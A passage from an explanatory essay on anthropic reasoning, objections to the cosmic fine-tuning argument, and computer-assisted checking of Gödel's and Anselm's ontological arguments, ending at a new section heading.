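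*Against Anthropic Shadow* had reached much the same result earlier, and identified conditions under which the shadow returns. There must be a great many inhabited planets, and the reference class must contain only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Somebody is then sure to survive however deadly the eruptions are, so a person's survival is no longer evidence about how deadly they are. But it is hard to say what "the same point" would mean for aliens, and SIA removes the shadow even under these conditions. Correcting the geological record had looked like ordinary statistics before this work, but anyone who still wants to do it now has to defend an unusual reference class.

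### Whether these credences have a right answer

Thomas thinks there is a correct way for Jack to divide his credence between being Jack and being Jill. Adlam denies that pure cases of this sort have a correct answer. She distinguishes them from ordinary uncertainty about where or when you are. If you wake up without a clock, you may not know the time, but a biological process determined when you woke, and you can learn how it works. In a pure case, by contrast, a man who thinks he is Dr. Evil hears that someone has made a perfect duplicate of him, with the same experiences. He knows every physical fact about both men, and no process placed him in one body instead of the other. Adlam argues that he may divide his credence between the two however he likes, as long as his credences obey the rules of probability.

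If Adlam is right, Bostrom's urn is a poor guide to birth ranks. Simpson drew a ball by a process he could investigate, and he would have to change his calculation if the balls were sticky or badly mixed. No process picked your birth rank from all the ranks there will ever be. She therefore holds that Doomsday reasoners may assign equal credence to every rank but can't demand that others do the same.

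Many people find this hard to accept. If none of the people you might be lives in a computer simulation, you can be certain that you don't. If only one of 1,000 identical people does, it seems you should still be nearly certain. Adlam replies that your certainty in the first case comes from knowing that experiences like yours never occur in a simulation. That is a claim about experiences, and a single simulated duplicate would make it false. Her reply explains how someone could be certain in the first case and free to choose a probability in the second, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks 999 to 1 is obviously the right answer.

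Adlam's argument also fits the Doomsday argument less well than it fits Dr. Evil. She defines a pure case as one involving people with identical experiences, but a medieval farmer and a modern programmer have very different experiences, so each can tell which of the two she is. Adlam assumes that the scientific applications she discusses are pure cases, though she allows that someone could show otherwise.

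### Why the checks have not settled it

The table gives the verdicts of SSA, with all observers in the reference class, and of SIA. Each case starts from even odds.

| Case | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, in the dark | 50% | about 1 in a million |
| Heads, after seeing a red jacket | 99.9999% | 50% |
| 200 billion humans, given your birth rank | 99.9% | 50% |
| Eve becomes pregnant | less than 1 in a billion | 50% |
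| The universe with fewer observers | 50% | about 1 in a trillion |

If heads in the coin toss has a probability of 50% both before and after you see your red jacket, the jacket can't be evidence about the coin. By Bayes's theorem, you must then have thought a red jacket equally likely after heads and after tails. Yet after tails, all but one of 1,000,001 people wear blue. To keep both 50% answers, as many people would like to, you have to deny either that you were equally likely to be any of those people or that ordinary updating applies to facts about who you are. Adlam favors a position of this kind in a closely related puzzle.

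The checks were good at revealing such conflicts, and at catching people who had left out evidence, as Gott did with Stonehenge and Ćirković and colleagues did with survival. Nearly everyone accepts the rules those mistakes break. Choosing between SSA and SIA is different, because each check needs a standard from outside the dispute. Burock traces the difficulty to the lack of any known process that selects observers. Where there is such a process, people can measure its effect, as they could by timing waits at a bus stop. If the gaps between buses are equally often 8 and 16 minutes, a passenger who arrives at a random time is twice as likely to arrive during a long gap. Her average wait is therefore 6 minutes and 40 seconds, which is 40 seconds longer than half the average gap.

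Scientists who need an answer have to say which rule they used. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, considered machines that copy themselves, spread from galaxy to galaxy and leave no room for observers like us. Under SSA, our existence in an untouched region is little evidence of how much of the universe the machines have filled, since observers can only be where the machines are not. Under SIA, his model favors a universe with as many observers as possible. Observers are most numerous when civilizations arise often, even though some of them release machines, and at that maximum the machines have filled about 63% of space. Kipping gives both answers and remarks that no definitive theory of anthropic reasoning exists.

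## What has exposed errors in arguments from cosmic fine-tuning?

Like the Doomsday argument, the argument from cosmic fine-tuning needs a rule for reasoning from a person's own existence, but it also relies on claims about physics, about chance and about what a designer would do. Written out in full, it has six premises:

1. The constants of physics and the universe's early conditions could have been different.
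2. Life can exist only if they fall within narrow ranges.
3. If there is one universe and nobody designed it, they were very unlikely to fall within those ranges.
4. If there is a designer, or if there are many universes with different constants, we were much more likely to find ourselves in a universe that permits life.
5. An observation supports a hypothesis that makes it likely over one that makes it unlikely.
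6. A designer, or a vast collection of universes, was not too improbable to begin with.

The conclusion is that there is probably a designer, or that there are probably many universes (a "multiverse").

Published versions of the argument tend to be shorter. *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning* (Colyvan, Garfield and Priest, 2005) sets out and attacks a version that goes directly from "life needs roughly these constants" and "life exists" to "the universe as we find it is improbable". Colyvan, Garfield and Priest accepted the physics but denied that the improbability follows from it.

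### Auditing the premises

The claim that the constants could have been different depends partly on what future physics finds. Einstein hoped for laws so strict that they would leave no constant free, and if such laws exist, the probability of the actual values is 1. There are smaller precedents, such as the ideal gas constant, which physicists measured long before a deeper theory let them derive it, as Roush (2003) points out in *Copernicus, Kant, and the anthropic cosmological principles*. She therefore considers fine-tuning "more of a lack than a positive result of physics".

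The narrow ranges have better support. According to Roush, most atomic nuclei would be unstable if the strong force that holds them together were half as strong. But many calculations change one constant and hold the rest fixed, so they don't show whether a change in one could make up for a change in another. In *The Universe's Fine-Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, Fumagalli (2025) reports that some physicists find certain examples less impressive than claimed, though most critics of the argument accept that at least some of the tuning is real.

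The fourth premise requires different things for the two conclusions. For a designer, it requires some idea of what the designer would want. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, says the argument depends crucially on its not being improbable that God would make a fine-tuned universe, and critics object that nobody can know this probability. A defender could make do with a low probability. If chance had a one in 10⁶⁰ probability of producing life and a designer had a one in a million probability, the designer would still be 10⁵⁴ times more likely to produce it. But a defender would need some idea of the designer's aims to claim even a one in a million probability.

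Improbability alone would not be enough. Any particular hand of cards is as unlikely as a particular royal flush, and the flush looks suspicious only because a cheat would want it. Even a good rival explanation may not be enough, which is why the list needs its last premise. Suppose a woman wins a lottery at odds of one in ten million. Her win would have been certain if somebody had rigged the draw for her. But if the chance of such rigging was one in a billion beforehand, it is still only about 1% after she wins.

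Fumagalli's own version of the argument has no such premise. In his version, if fine-tuning is much more likely on some other hypothesis than on chance, we should endorse an explanation other than chance. He does want the alternatives to be plausible at first sight, but that amounts to the missing premise. Physics may one day help to supply that premise for the multiverse. Wilson (2024), in *Does fine-tuning support the existence of a multiverse?*, argues that the multiverse hypothesis looks much less ad hoc if there is independent physical evidence for it.

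### Probability over an infinite range

The third premise, that the constants were unlikely to permit life by chance, has had the most damaging audit. McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine-Tuning Argument*, concluded that narrow ranges yield no probability at all. (Two of the three are the McGrews who defended the resurrection, so hostility to religion was not the motive.)

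An example from Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, shows the problem. A constant K has the value 12.4, and life requires it to be between 8.0 and 20.2. If K could have had any value from 0 to 1,000,000, all equally likely, the probability that it would permit life is 12.2/1,000,000, or about 0.00001. But suppose the laws make sense for every positive value of K, without limit. Divide the possible values into intervals of length 1, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on forever. If no value is favored, every interval has the same probability p, and the probabilities must add up to 1. But

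p + p + p + …

is 0 if p is 0 and infinite if p is anything more. No choice of p gives 1, so "all values are equally likely" makes no sense here. This is called the normalization problem.

McGrew and colleagues raised what Pruss calls the coarse-tuning objection against the possible reply that the life-permitting range has a probability of effectively zero, just as the argument needs. If life could exist for any K between 0.0000000001 and 10,000,000,000, nobody would find that remarkable. Yet compared with an infinite range, this interval is as negligible as the one from 8.0 to 20.2, so anyone impressed by the narrow interval should be equally impressed by the wide one.

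Many defenders instead restrict the range of values the constants could take. Leslie compared our universe to a fly that a bullet has hit on an otherwise empty stretch of wall. The hit suggests a marksman, even if flies cover some distant part of the wall. Colyvan and colleagues asked how large the empty stretch has to be. If the range is too small, life was likely anyway, and if it is infinite, the probability of life is zero, so they joked that the choice of range needs to be fine-tuned. Fumagalli has a better answer than Leslie's, taken from the physicist Luke Barnes. Current theories are well defined only up to the Planck scale, an extreme of energy and distance, which limits the range without an arbitrary choice.

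Even a limited range leaves open how probability is spread within it. Suppose K must lie between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶. If K is equally likely to fall in any two intervals of the same length, the probability that it permits life is about 0.001%. If K is equally likely to fall in each tenfold interval, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100, the probability is 3.4%, nearly 3,000 times as high. Colyvan and colleagues add that if nobody knows how the probability is spread, K's actual value is as good a reason to think the probability was concentrated near 12.4 as to think somebody chose K's value.

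Pruss instead gave up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive cases add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without it, every finite interval can have probability 0 while the whole range has probability 1. He defended this with the example of a bomb that will go off somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more likely than any other. You would be foolish to worry that it will go off near you, but if it did, you should suspect that someone had aimed it. This reasoning seems sound even though ordinary probability theory can't represent it. Pruss accepted that coarse tuning is then also evidence for a designer.

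But giving up the rule has strange effects. Suppose someone picks two whole numbers without bias and shows you the first. Whatever it is, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so you should be sure that the second is larger. If you had seen the second number first, you would have been equally sure that the first was larger. Pruss himself ended by worrying that a more serious objection might lie behind this one. He later offered a different solution that keeps the classical rules in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2020).

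*Fine tuning in the context of Bayesian theory testing* replies that the normalization problem affects every test of a theory with free constants, so an objection that defeats fine-tuning arguments would also undermine much of physics. This is a good reason to think the problem has some solution. But when physicists test an ordinary theory, new data usually correct a poor choice of starting range. In the fine-tuning case, there is only one value of each constant, and everybody already knows that it permits life.

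The normalization objection exposed the mistake of inferring a low probability from a narrow range alone. The inference also depends on a premise that was left unstated, about how probability is spread over values no one has observed. Defenders can supply that premise, but they have to argue for it.

### One roll of the dice

The next objection applies to the multiverse but not to a designer. In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking described a gambler who walks up to a table, sees a double six and concludes that people must have been rolling for a while. His reasoning is wrong, because this roll had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many came before it. Hacking called this the inverse gambler's fallacy. He thought that people who infer many universes from the tuning of ours commit it, because other universes don't make this one any more likely to permit life.

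Roger White developed the point in 2000. More universes make it more likely that some universe permits life, but we know something more specific, that this one does. If White feels sick, he can infer that somebody is sick. If that were all he knew, it might be some evidence that Adam got drunk last night, but it isn't when White knows that the sick person is himself.

Defenders answer with a selection effect. Suppose the gambler is asleep in the next room, and his friends will wake him only if a double six comes up. With one roll, the chance that they wake him is 1/36, or about 3%. With 100 rolls, it is 1 − (35/36)¹⁰⁰, or about 94%. So if they wake him, he has good evidence of many rolls. Bradley (2009) argues in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that fine-tuning supports a multiverse once we account for the procedure that selects a universe for observation. White can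 reply that the sleeping gambler existed all along and would have been woken by any double six, whereas nobody was waiting to be placed in whichever universe turned out to permit life.

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, thought that people could trade analogies forever, so they calculated what different rules for reasoning from one's own existence imply. In their toy model there is either one universe or four. An observer finds herself in a room that could have been any of four equally likely colors and is black. The color stands for the ordinary details of her life. The table shows how much her evidence multiplies the odds that there are four universes.

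| Rule | Every universe has an observer | Each has a 1 in 10 chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1 | 3.4 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| Someone, somewhere, has my evidence | 2.7 | 3.8 |

All three rules favor the multiverse when life is rare. SSA favors it because the chance of there being any observer is 0.1 with one universe and 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34, with four. SIA supports the multiverse to the same degree with or without fine-tuning. White had noticed that SIA gives tuning no special role, but he also thought that stricter tuning would weaken SIA's case for a multiverse. He was mistaken, as the table shows, because tuning reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor on both hypotheses.

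Isaacs and colleagues also proved a more general result. Suppose there are either one or two universes, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of life. The chance that exactly one is inhabited is 0.10 if there is one universe and 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 if there are two. If exactly one is inhabited, its inhabitants see the same things whether or not there is also an empty one. So any rule that treats empty universes as making no difference to the evidence must raise the odds on two universes by a factor of at least 1.8. The proof assumes that what happens in one universe is independent of what happens in the others. Isaacs and colleagues admit this is unrealistic, but Hacking and White assumed it too.

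White was right that the specific evidence matters, and the third rule in the table shows what goes wrong without it. Isaacs and colleagues imagine someone reading a 410-page book of random letters. A single universe has room for only a tiny share of the possible books, so it is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely that someone, somewhere, reads exactly this one if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes. By the third rule, a reader who gave that multiverse a probability of one in a million should become almost certain of it after reading the random letters.

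*Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence* defends White by separating the evidence that our universe exists from the evidence that it is fine-tuned. In its example, a separate coin toss decides whether each of two rooms exists. Each room that exists contains a sleeper, who wakes only if a pair of dice comes up double six. Jane wakes without knowing which room she is in. Before she takes any evidence into account, the probability that both rooms exist is 1/4. Given that this room exists, the probability is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 given that she is also awake. If universes are like these rooms, the existence of our universe supports a multiverse, but its fine-tuning adds no further support.

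Both calculations are correct, and the disagreement is about whether to take the existence of our universe for granted before considering its constants. That has to be settled to know whether fine-tuning is what raises the probability of other universes. It doesn't affect how likely they are, because that estimate should use all the evidence, and Jane's probability rises from 1/4 to 1/2 either way.

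This check exposed a hidden premise about what counts as background, but it has mostly shifted the dispute rather than resolved it. In 2024, Saad's *Fine-Tuning Should Make Us More Confident that Other Universes Exist* sided with the multiverse, while Boyce and Swenson's *The Fine-Tuning Argument Against the Multiverse* argued that if Hacking and White are right, fine-tuning tends to favor a single universe. Boyce's *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse* (2025) still contested the analogies with selection effects.

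Parallel cases have not helped much. Nobody is puzzled that the Earth orbits at a comfortable distance from the Sun, because many planets orbit at other distances, but astronomers have observed other planets, unlike other universes. Friederich (2018) examined two problems in which a similar inference looks sound and found independent evidence for the conclusion in both. The two problems therefore only weakly support making the inference without such evidence.

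### The firing squad

In the 2000s the philosopher Elliott Sober raised an objection that also applies to arguments for a designer. He argued that, given that we exist, we were certain to observe constants that permit life, whether they arose by design or by chance. The observation therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and favors neither.

A story Leslie published in the late 1980s counts against this reasoning. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. The prisoner could say that if they hadn't missed, he wouldn't be there to wonder about it. This is true, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss.

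The prisoner should be suspicious, as an example with a smaller squad shows. Suppose each of five shooters has a 1 in 10 chance of missing by accident, so that all five miss by accident in one execution out of 100,000. Suppose also that in one execution out of 1,000, somebody has bribed the squad to miss. In 100 million executions, 100,000 prisoners survive because of a bribe and about 1,000 by luck, so a survivor should be 99% sure of a bribe. If he ignores his survival, as Sober's reasoning requires, he will put the chance of a bribe at 0.1%, and almost all survivors who do this will be badly wrong.

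Thomas found the same mistake in work on the anthropic shadow. But Sober's side can reply that the prisoner was alive before the shots and knew he might die, whereas nobody existed before the constants had their values. To apply the lesson of the firing squad to fine-tuning, Leslie must also assume that we can treat our own existence as something that might not have happened, and reason from what we would have expected beforehand. SSA and SIA are two proposals for how to do this.

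Fumagalli avoids some of this by using as evidence the discovery that only a narrow range of constants would permit life, rather than the already known fact that the actual constants do. The discovery surprised physicists, who could have found that almost any values would permit life. Fumagalli quotes Sober himself as accepting, in 2019, that selection effects don't undermine this kind of evidence.

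Discovering that the laws of physics are demanding can matter even to someone who already knows that life exists. Suppose that demanding and lenient laws were equally likely at first, and that constants set by chance permit life one time in a million under demanding laws and half the time under lenient ones. If chance set the constants, the probability that the laws are demanding, given that life exists, is only about 0.000002. If a designer ensured life under either kind of law and had no preference between them, that probability is still 0.5. The discovery therefore favors a designer over chance by about 250,000 to 1.

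The argument depends on the assumption that the designer "didn't care which" laws held. If a designer would much prefer lenient laws, under which life is easy to arrange, the discovery favors design far less. Leslie's story exposes an error in Sober's original objection, but repairing the argument brings back the question of what a designer would want.

### Conclusions that undermine their own evidence

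Another test is to suppose that the conclusion is true and ask what that would imply about the evidence for it. Some theories of a very large or long-lasting universe have difficulty passing this test because of Boltzmann brains.

Boltzmann considered the possibility that our orderly surroundings are a rare accident in a universe that is mostly disordered. Particles moving at random will occasionally form something orderly, but small accidents are enormously more common than large ones. The particles are far more likely to form a single brain, with false memories of a childhood, than a hundred billion galaxies. Such a brain would last only a moment. But if the universe goes on forever and such accidents keep happening, these brains will eventually outnumber people who evolved on planets, and some of them will have exactly your present thoughts.

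Suppose a physicist accepts a theory because of measurements she remembers reading about, and the theory implies that nearly everyone with her memories is a Boltzmann brain. Such a brain's memories are accidental and don't come from real measurements. If she believes the theory, she should distrust her memories, and then she has no reason to believe the theory. The physicist Sean Carroll calls such theories cognitively unstable, because they can't be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving them very little credence rather than concluding that we are Boltzmann brains.

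The instability is real, but it doesn't prove that the theory is false. If a man finds an entry in his diary saying that he fills it with random lies, he can't use the entry as evidence that he does, though the entry may still be true. Carroll needs another premise to get from "nobody could have good reason to believe this" to "this is improbable".

SSA offers a more direct objection to the theory. Most brains that formed by accident would have jumbled experiences. If only one observer in a million would have experiences as orderly as yours under the theory, and nearly all would under its rivals, your orderly experiences count against the theory by about a million to one. The objection works only if the reference class includes the jumbled brains. If the class contains only observers with experiences exactly like yours, your experiences are no evidence for or against the theory.

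A multiverse might pass this test, but its defenders have to show that ordinary observers are not a tiny minority in it. An infinite multiverse may contain infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many of the other kind. Cosmologists then need a rule for comparing the two infinite totals, and different rules give different proportions. They call this the measure problem, and it is unsolved. Like the normalization problem, it arises from trying to spread probability over something infinite.

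### Weinberg's prediction

Observation once tested a step in an argument of this kind. The cosmological constant is the energy of empty space, and a positive value makes the universe expand faster and faster. Calculations from particle physics gave values about 10¹²⁰ times too large, and many physicists expected some unknown principle to make the constant exactly zero.

In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg asked how large the cosmological constant could be in a universe with observers. Azhar and Linnemann (2024) explain the reasoning behind such limits in *Rethinking the Anthropic Principle*. If the constant is too large, space expands too fast for stars to form, and if it is too far below zero, the universe collapses before they can. Weinberg could use such a limit without defining an observer because he only had to assume that observers need galaxies.

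The limit alone predicts nothing surprising, since any theory has to allow for the galaxies we see. To get a prediction, Weinberg also had to assume that the cosmological constant varies between universes or regions, and that no value is favored within the small range that permits galaxies. Most observers should then find a nonzero value not very far below the limit.

In 1998 two teams of astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a small positive cosmological constant, about 10⁻¹²² in the natural units of gravity and quantum theory. In *The array size of the universe*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports an estimate that the constant could be about 2,000 times larger without preventing galaxies from forming. He describes Weinberg's prediction as too high by that factor, but still a vast improvement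 on an error of a factor of 10¹²⁰.

If observers were equally common at every value up to the limit, the chance of observing a value as small as ours would be 1 in 2,000. But galaxies become scarce well before the limit. Weinberg, Hugo Martel and Paul Shapiro estimated how much matter would end up in galaxies at each value. Their estimates put the chance between about 5% and 12%, so the observed value is a little low but not shockingly low.

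The measurement counted strongly against the main rival, a principle that makes the constant exactly zero. It did not test whether the constant has other values elsewhere, because astronomers measured it in only one universe. It also did not establish that no value is favored. If every power of ten from 10⁻²⁰⁰ up to the limit were equally likely, the chance of a constant as large as ours would be about 4%, and most observers would find the constant too small to detect.

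The choice between SSA and SIA matters here too. Aaronson points out that if no value of the constant is favored beforehand, halving it makes it half as likely but may double the number of observers in the region of space that can affect us. Under SIA the two effects cancel, leaving no prediction. Raphael Bousso and colleagues avoided this by noting that stars burn out, so a larger region doesn't keep producing observers in proportion to its size. Their calculation peaks close to the observed value, but they made it after astronomers had measured the constant. Aaronson thinks physicists can still invent too many anthropic stories to fit too few numbers, and he wants one to predict a number nobody has measured yet.

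## Can writing an argument out formally expose flaws that readers miss?

Critics of the fine-tuning argument found its hidden premise about probability by asking what each step required. A stricter method is to write every premise in symbols and have a computer work out what follows, because a computer can't fill gaps with common sense as a sympathetic reader does. The most thoroughly studied case is a proof of God's existence by the logician Kurt Gödel.

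*Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) describes how Gödel's ontological proof became known. In spring 1970, Gödel asked Dana Scott, a fellow logician at Princeton, to preserve some papers in case he died and to keep them confidential. Scott soon presented a slightly modified version of the proof in a seminar, which still embarrasses him. Commentaries have appeared ever since.

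### The argument in plain words

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury defined God as something than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argued that such a being must exist because existing would make it greater. Leibniz objected that Anselm had only assumed that such a being is possible. Gödel tried to prove that too. He started from the undefined idea of a "positive" property and called a being God-like if it has every positive property. Scott's version has five axioms:

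1. Either a property or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. Positive properties are necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The fifth axiom depends on two definitions. A property is an "essence" of a thing if the thing has it and it necessarily implies every property the thing has. A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences must have an instance.

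The proof first shows that God is possible. Suppose nothing could have a certain positive property. Then it is trivially true that anything with the property also has its negation, because there could be no exceptions. By axiom 2 the negation is positive, which axiom 1 rules out. So every positive property could have an instance, including being God-like, which is positive by axiom 3.

The proof then moves from possible to necessary existence. A God-like being has only positive properties, because if it had any other property, the negation of that property would be positive and the being would have both. By axiom 4, those positive properties are positive in every possible world, so a God-like being in any world has all of them. Being God-like is therefore an essence of any God-like being. By axiom 5, such a being also has necessary existence, so its essence must have an instance. So if a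 God-like being exists in one possible world, one exists in every world that is possible from there, including ours.

### How LEO-II found a contradiction

Existing theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, could not handle this mixture of necessity and statements about all properties. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo got around this in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* by translating the argument into statements about possible worlds. "Necessarily, it is raining" becomes "it is raining in every world that is possible from this one", and a prover can treat worlds like any other objects. They gave Scott's version to the prover LEO-II, which confirmed in a tenth of a second that positive properties could have instances. Another program, Nitpick, found a model, meaning a miniature situation in which all the axioms are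 true, so Scott's axioms don't contradict each other.

Gödel's 1970 manuscript defines "essence" slightly differently. It requires an essence to imply all of a thing's properties, but doesn't require the thing to have the essence. Benzmüller (2022), in *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, recalls that without this clause Nitpick no longer found a model. That suggested trying to derive a contradiction, and LEO-II succeeded. The machine's proof took a long time to understand, but its main idea is short:

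1. Nothing is different from itself. It is therefore trivially true that anything different from itself is also wise, or green, or whatever you like.
2. By Gödel's definition, being different from itself is then an essence of every single thing.
3. A thing has necessary existence only if each of its essences must have an instance. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing can have necessary existence.
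4. But necessary existence is positive, and every positive property could have an instance. So something could have necessary existence, which contradicts step 3.

Gödel's premises contradict each other, so anything follows from them, including that there is no God, and his version of the argument supports nothing. Under his definition, axioms 1, 2 and 5 are enough to produce the contradiction. A reader who judged these axioms separately might have given each a probability of 0.9 and, treating them as independent, put the chance that all three are true at 0.73, when it is actually zero. Since at least one must be false, their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so nobody can consistently give all three a probability above two-thirds of being true.

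Scott's extra clause blocks step 2, because nothing has the property of being different from itself. Scott didn't know that he was repairing a flaw, and Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel-Paleo call his reason for adding the clause "cosmetic". Gödel had included the clause in earlier notes, and it is still unclear whether he left it out on purpose in 1970.

### Had readers really missed it?

In the abstract of *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say that the contradiction went unnoticed until LEO-II found it in 2013. But the philosopher Robert Adams had come close to finding it in 1995, in his introduction to Gödel's manuscript. He observed that a property necessarily false of everything would be an essence of every object, and that undesirable conclusions followed, though he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent.

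The mathematician Timothy Chow later called the flaw a minor bug that people had already known how to fix, and said the computer had only shown how bad it was. Benzmueller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, replied on the same mailing list and asked for any earlier report of the inconsistency. Both had a point, since Adams had found the faulty definition by reading, but it took a machine to show that it led to a contradiction. The contradiction matters more because a reader can tolerate an odd definition but can't accept inconsistent axioms. Readers also had less chance to find it than four decades of commentary suggest, because many probably knew Scott's version of the argument, which doesn't have the flaw.

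### Everything true becomes necessary

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply modal collapse, which means that whatever is true is necessarily true. Many people find this unacceptable. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out the implication, and the provers confirmed it.

Suppose that it is raining in Paris and that a God-like being exists. The being then has the rather artificial property of being such that it is raining in Paris. Being God-like is its essence and necessarily implies all its properties, including this one. So it is raining in Paris in every possible world that has a God-like being. By an earlier step in the argument, every possible world has one. It is therefore necessarily true that it is raining in Paris, and the same reasoning makes every other truth necessary.

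Anyone who thinks Paris might have been dry has to reject an axiom or the free use of such artificial properties. Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel welcomed the collapse. Even after a computer shows that the axioms imply the collapse, people have to decide whether that is a reason to give them up.

The formal proof also answered one criticism of the argument. Gödel's readers had usually assumed a strong modal logic called S5, and some had objected to it, but the proof needs only a weaker logic called KB. KB's one special assumption is that possibility is symmetric: if world B is possible from world A, then A is possible from B. The proof uses this to reason from a possible world where God exists back to ours. Without it, Nitpick found a counterexample to Scott's version with two worlds. The first is possible from the second, but not the other way round, and only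 the first contains a God-like being. So in the second world God is possible but does not exist.

### What Gödel meant by "any number"

Formalizing Gödel's ontological argument exposed a premise in a footnote that a reader could easily have taken for a minor remark. Gödel's 1970 manuscript says that the combination of two positive properties is positive, and the footnote extends this to "any number of summands". Scott's version instead takes it as an axiom that being God-like is positive. When Benzmüller and Scott formalized the manuscript as closely as they could and repaired its definition of essence, the provers couldn't derive the possibility of God until the footnote became an axiom. A God-like being has all the positive properties, and there may be infinitely many, so combining them two at a time may never be enough.

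Benzmüller and Scott also found a second repair, which keeps the definition of essence unchanged and stops the empty property from implying everything. But they could not tell whether Gödel's argument still works in a logic called S4, which does not assume symmetry, because the provers found no proof and Nitpick found no counterexample.

Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, settled this with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The argument does work in S4, and even without any special assumption about which worlds are possible from which. Scott's simpler axiom isn't enough for that, so the two versions are less alike than they look. But the first proofs used an odd case of "any number", a combination of no properties, which Benzmüller thought too trivial to be convincing. He reread the footnote as requiring at least two different properties and proved the results again, though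 one version of the argument then needed a further change to its definitions. The vague phrase had caused no trouble in ordinary prose, but because the first proofs relied on the empty case, he had to ask whether Gödel's "any number" included zero.

### Shorter proofs and begging the question

Computers have also helped people find shorter arguments. In *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, Benzmüller (2020) reduced the axioms to three: being different from itself is not positive, any property that a positive property implies is positive, and being God-like is positive. Modal collapse doesn't follow from them.

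The new axiom uses "implies" where Gödel's uses "necessarily implies", and this weaker condition makes the axiom much stronger. One property now implies another if everything that actually has the first also has the second. Suppose that being perfectly just is positive but nobody is perfectly just. Then being perfectly just trivially implies being cruel and being different from itself, so those would be positive too. The first two axioms therefore guarantee that every positive property has an actual instance. People who agree that being God-like is positive, but doubt that anything is God-like, have no reason to accept these axioms.

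Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had a similar experience with Anselm's argument. In 1991 they reconstructed it with three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived. (In their logic, "there is" also covers things that don't exist.)
- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- If the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived doesn't exist, then something greater than it can be conceived.

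*A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reports that the theorem prover Prover9 needed only one premise. The argument drawn from its proof supposes that the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived doesn't exist. By the third premise, something greater than it can then be conceived. In the paper's logic, a statement that one thing is greater than "the so-and-so" can be true only if there is a so-and-so. So there is a thing than which nothing greater can be conceived, and something greater than it can be conceived, a contradiction.

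The argument is valid, but its premise contains very little beyond the conclusion. The second half of the premise can't be true, because nothing can be greater than the thing than which nothing greater can be conceived. The premise therefore amounts to saying that Anselm's greatest thing exists, just as "if that isn't a Rembrandt, two and two make five" is only an emphatic way of saying that it is a Rembrandt.

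In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging*, Rushby proposed three formal criteria for when a premise begs the question. Every formalization of Anselm's argument he examined had a premise that begged the question by at least one of them. He also showed that each formalization has a variant that assumes nothing about what "greater" means. Such a variant is open to the objection, made by Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo, that the same reasoning would prove the existence of an island than which no greater island can be conceived.

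A defender can reply that the premises of any valid argument already guarantee its conclusion. A premise is objectionable only if nobody would have a reason to believe it without already believing the conclusion. Anselm did offer a reason for his, which is that existing makes a thing greater. Formal criteria can show which premise the conclusion depends on, but not how good that reason is.

### When the symbols don't match the words

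Oppenheimer and Zalta later found that they had encoded their argument incorrectly. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), they explain that they had used one formula both to describe a thing and to say that the description fits something, which made the proof too easy. Pawel Garbacz had noticed some of their mistakes in 2012. With a more faithful encoding, Prover9 needed all three premises. The one-premise argument is still valid in the logic they used, but it is not the proof Prover9 found.

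The translation of Gödel's argument carries a subtler risk, because the computer's language can express more than the original logic. For example, a computer can use the proposition "this is world *w*" to prove that for every possible world, some proposition is true only there. But the logic of Gödel's argument has no names for worlds, and Benzmüller constructed a model of that logic in which the claim is false. So a correct proof in the translation may not be a proof in the original logic.

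Benzmüller wrote programs to detect proofs that rely on names of worlds, and found that every result in the 2025 paper has a proof without them. In an earlier version of his article, he conjectured that no proof could rely on a world's name without the programs detecting it. In October 2026 a reader, Björn Lindheim, used a team of Claude agents to produce a counterexample, and Benzmüller corrected the programs. Within days, Lindheim's agents had also answered several questions that the article had left open.

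Checking an argument with a second system can catch some mistakes. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, rebuilt all thirty files behind the 2025 paper in the proof checker Lean. A program compared 548 pairs of statements in the two versions and found no differences. This protects well against copying errors and faults in one proof checker, but a faithful copy would repeat any misreading of Gödel in the first version.

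A certified proof usually settles a mathematical question because mathematicians agree on the axioms, but in Gödel's argument the axioms are the main thing in dispute. A prover also treats "positive" as a symbol without a meaning. Benzmüller and Scott replaced Gödel's axioms with matching ones about negative properties and proved that an evil-like being, with every negative property, necessarily exists. It has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being, with the labels swapped. So the proof doesn't show that "positive" means good. A believer has to supply that interpretation and then argue that the axioms are true of goodness.

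### Drawing the argument instead

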